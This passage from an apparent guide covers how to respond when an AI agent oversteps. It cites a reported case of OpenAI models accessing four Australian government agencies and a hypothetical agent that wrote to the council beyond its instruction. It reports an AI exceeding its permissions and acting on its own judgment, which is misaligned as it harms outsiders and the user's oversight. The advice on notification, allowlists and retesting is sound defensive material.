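Waiting for a complete investigation delays the apology. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI apologized in late September and named four government agencies that its models had accessed in June. That was an intrusion rather than a message, but the people affected by either need to hear quickly. A short notice on the first day, with a promise of more, is better than a full account three months later. If an organization's agent has leaked personal data, the GDPR generally requires the organization to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put the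 people concerned at risk.

The tone of a notice also matters. Landymore (2026), in *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization*, mocked OpenAI for ending its notice to affected organizations by wishing them the "best". A notice only needs a plain account of what happened and what the recipient should do.

**4. A named person should take responsibility.** Priya, not the agent, should send the correction and include a phone number she answers. At a company, one named person should handle all the replies so that recipients don't have to explain the problem to several employees.

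**5. Narrow the permission before restarting.** The fix depends on the cause. If the agent read "sort out" too broadly, Priya can name the three heating firms and the landlord as the only people it may write to. If it was trying to get around the landlord's failure to reply, she can tell it to check with her after two days without an answer. If it judged that he was breaking the law, she can tell it to raise such concerns only with her.

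All three instructions work only if the model follows them, so the software should also enforce an allowlist or limit the agent to drafts. Priya can then repeat the original request with sending switched off and see whether the agent tries to write to the council again. One clean run doesn't prove much, because the model may respond differently next time, so she should repeat the test several times, including with a landlord who never replies.
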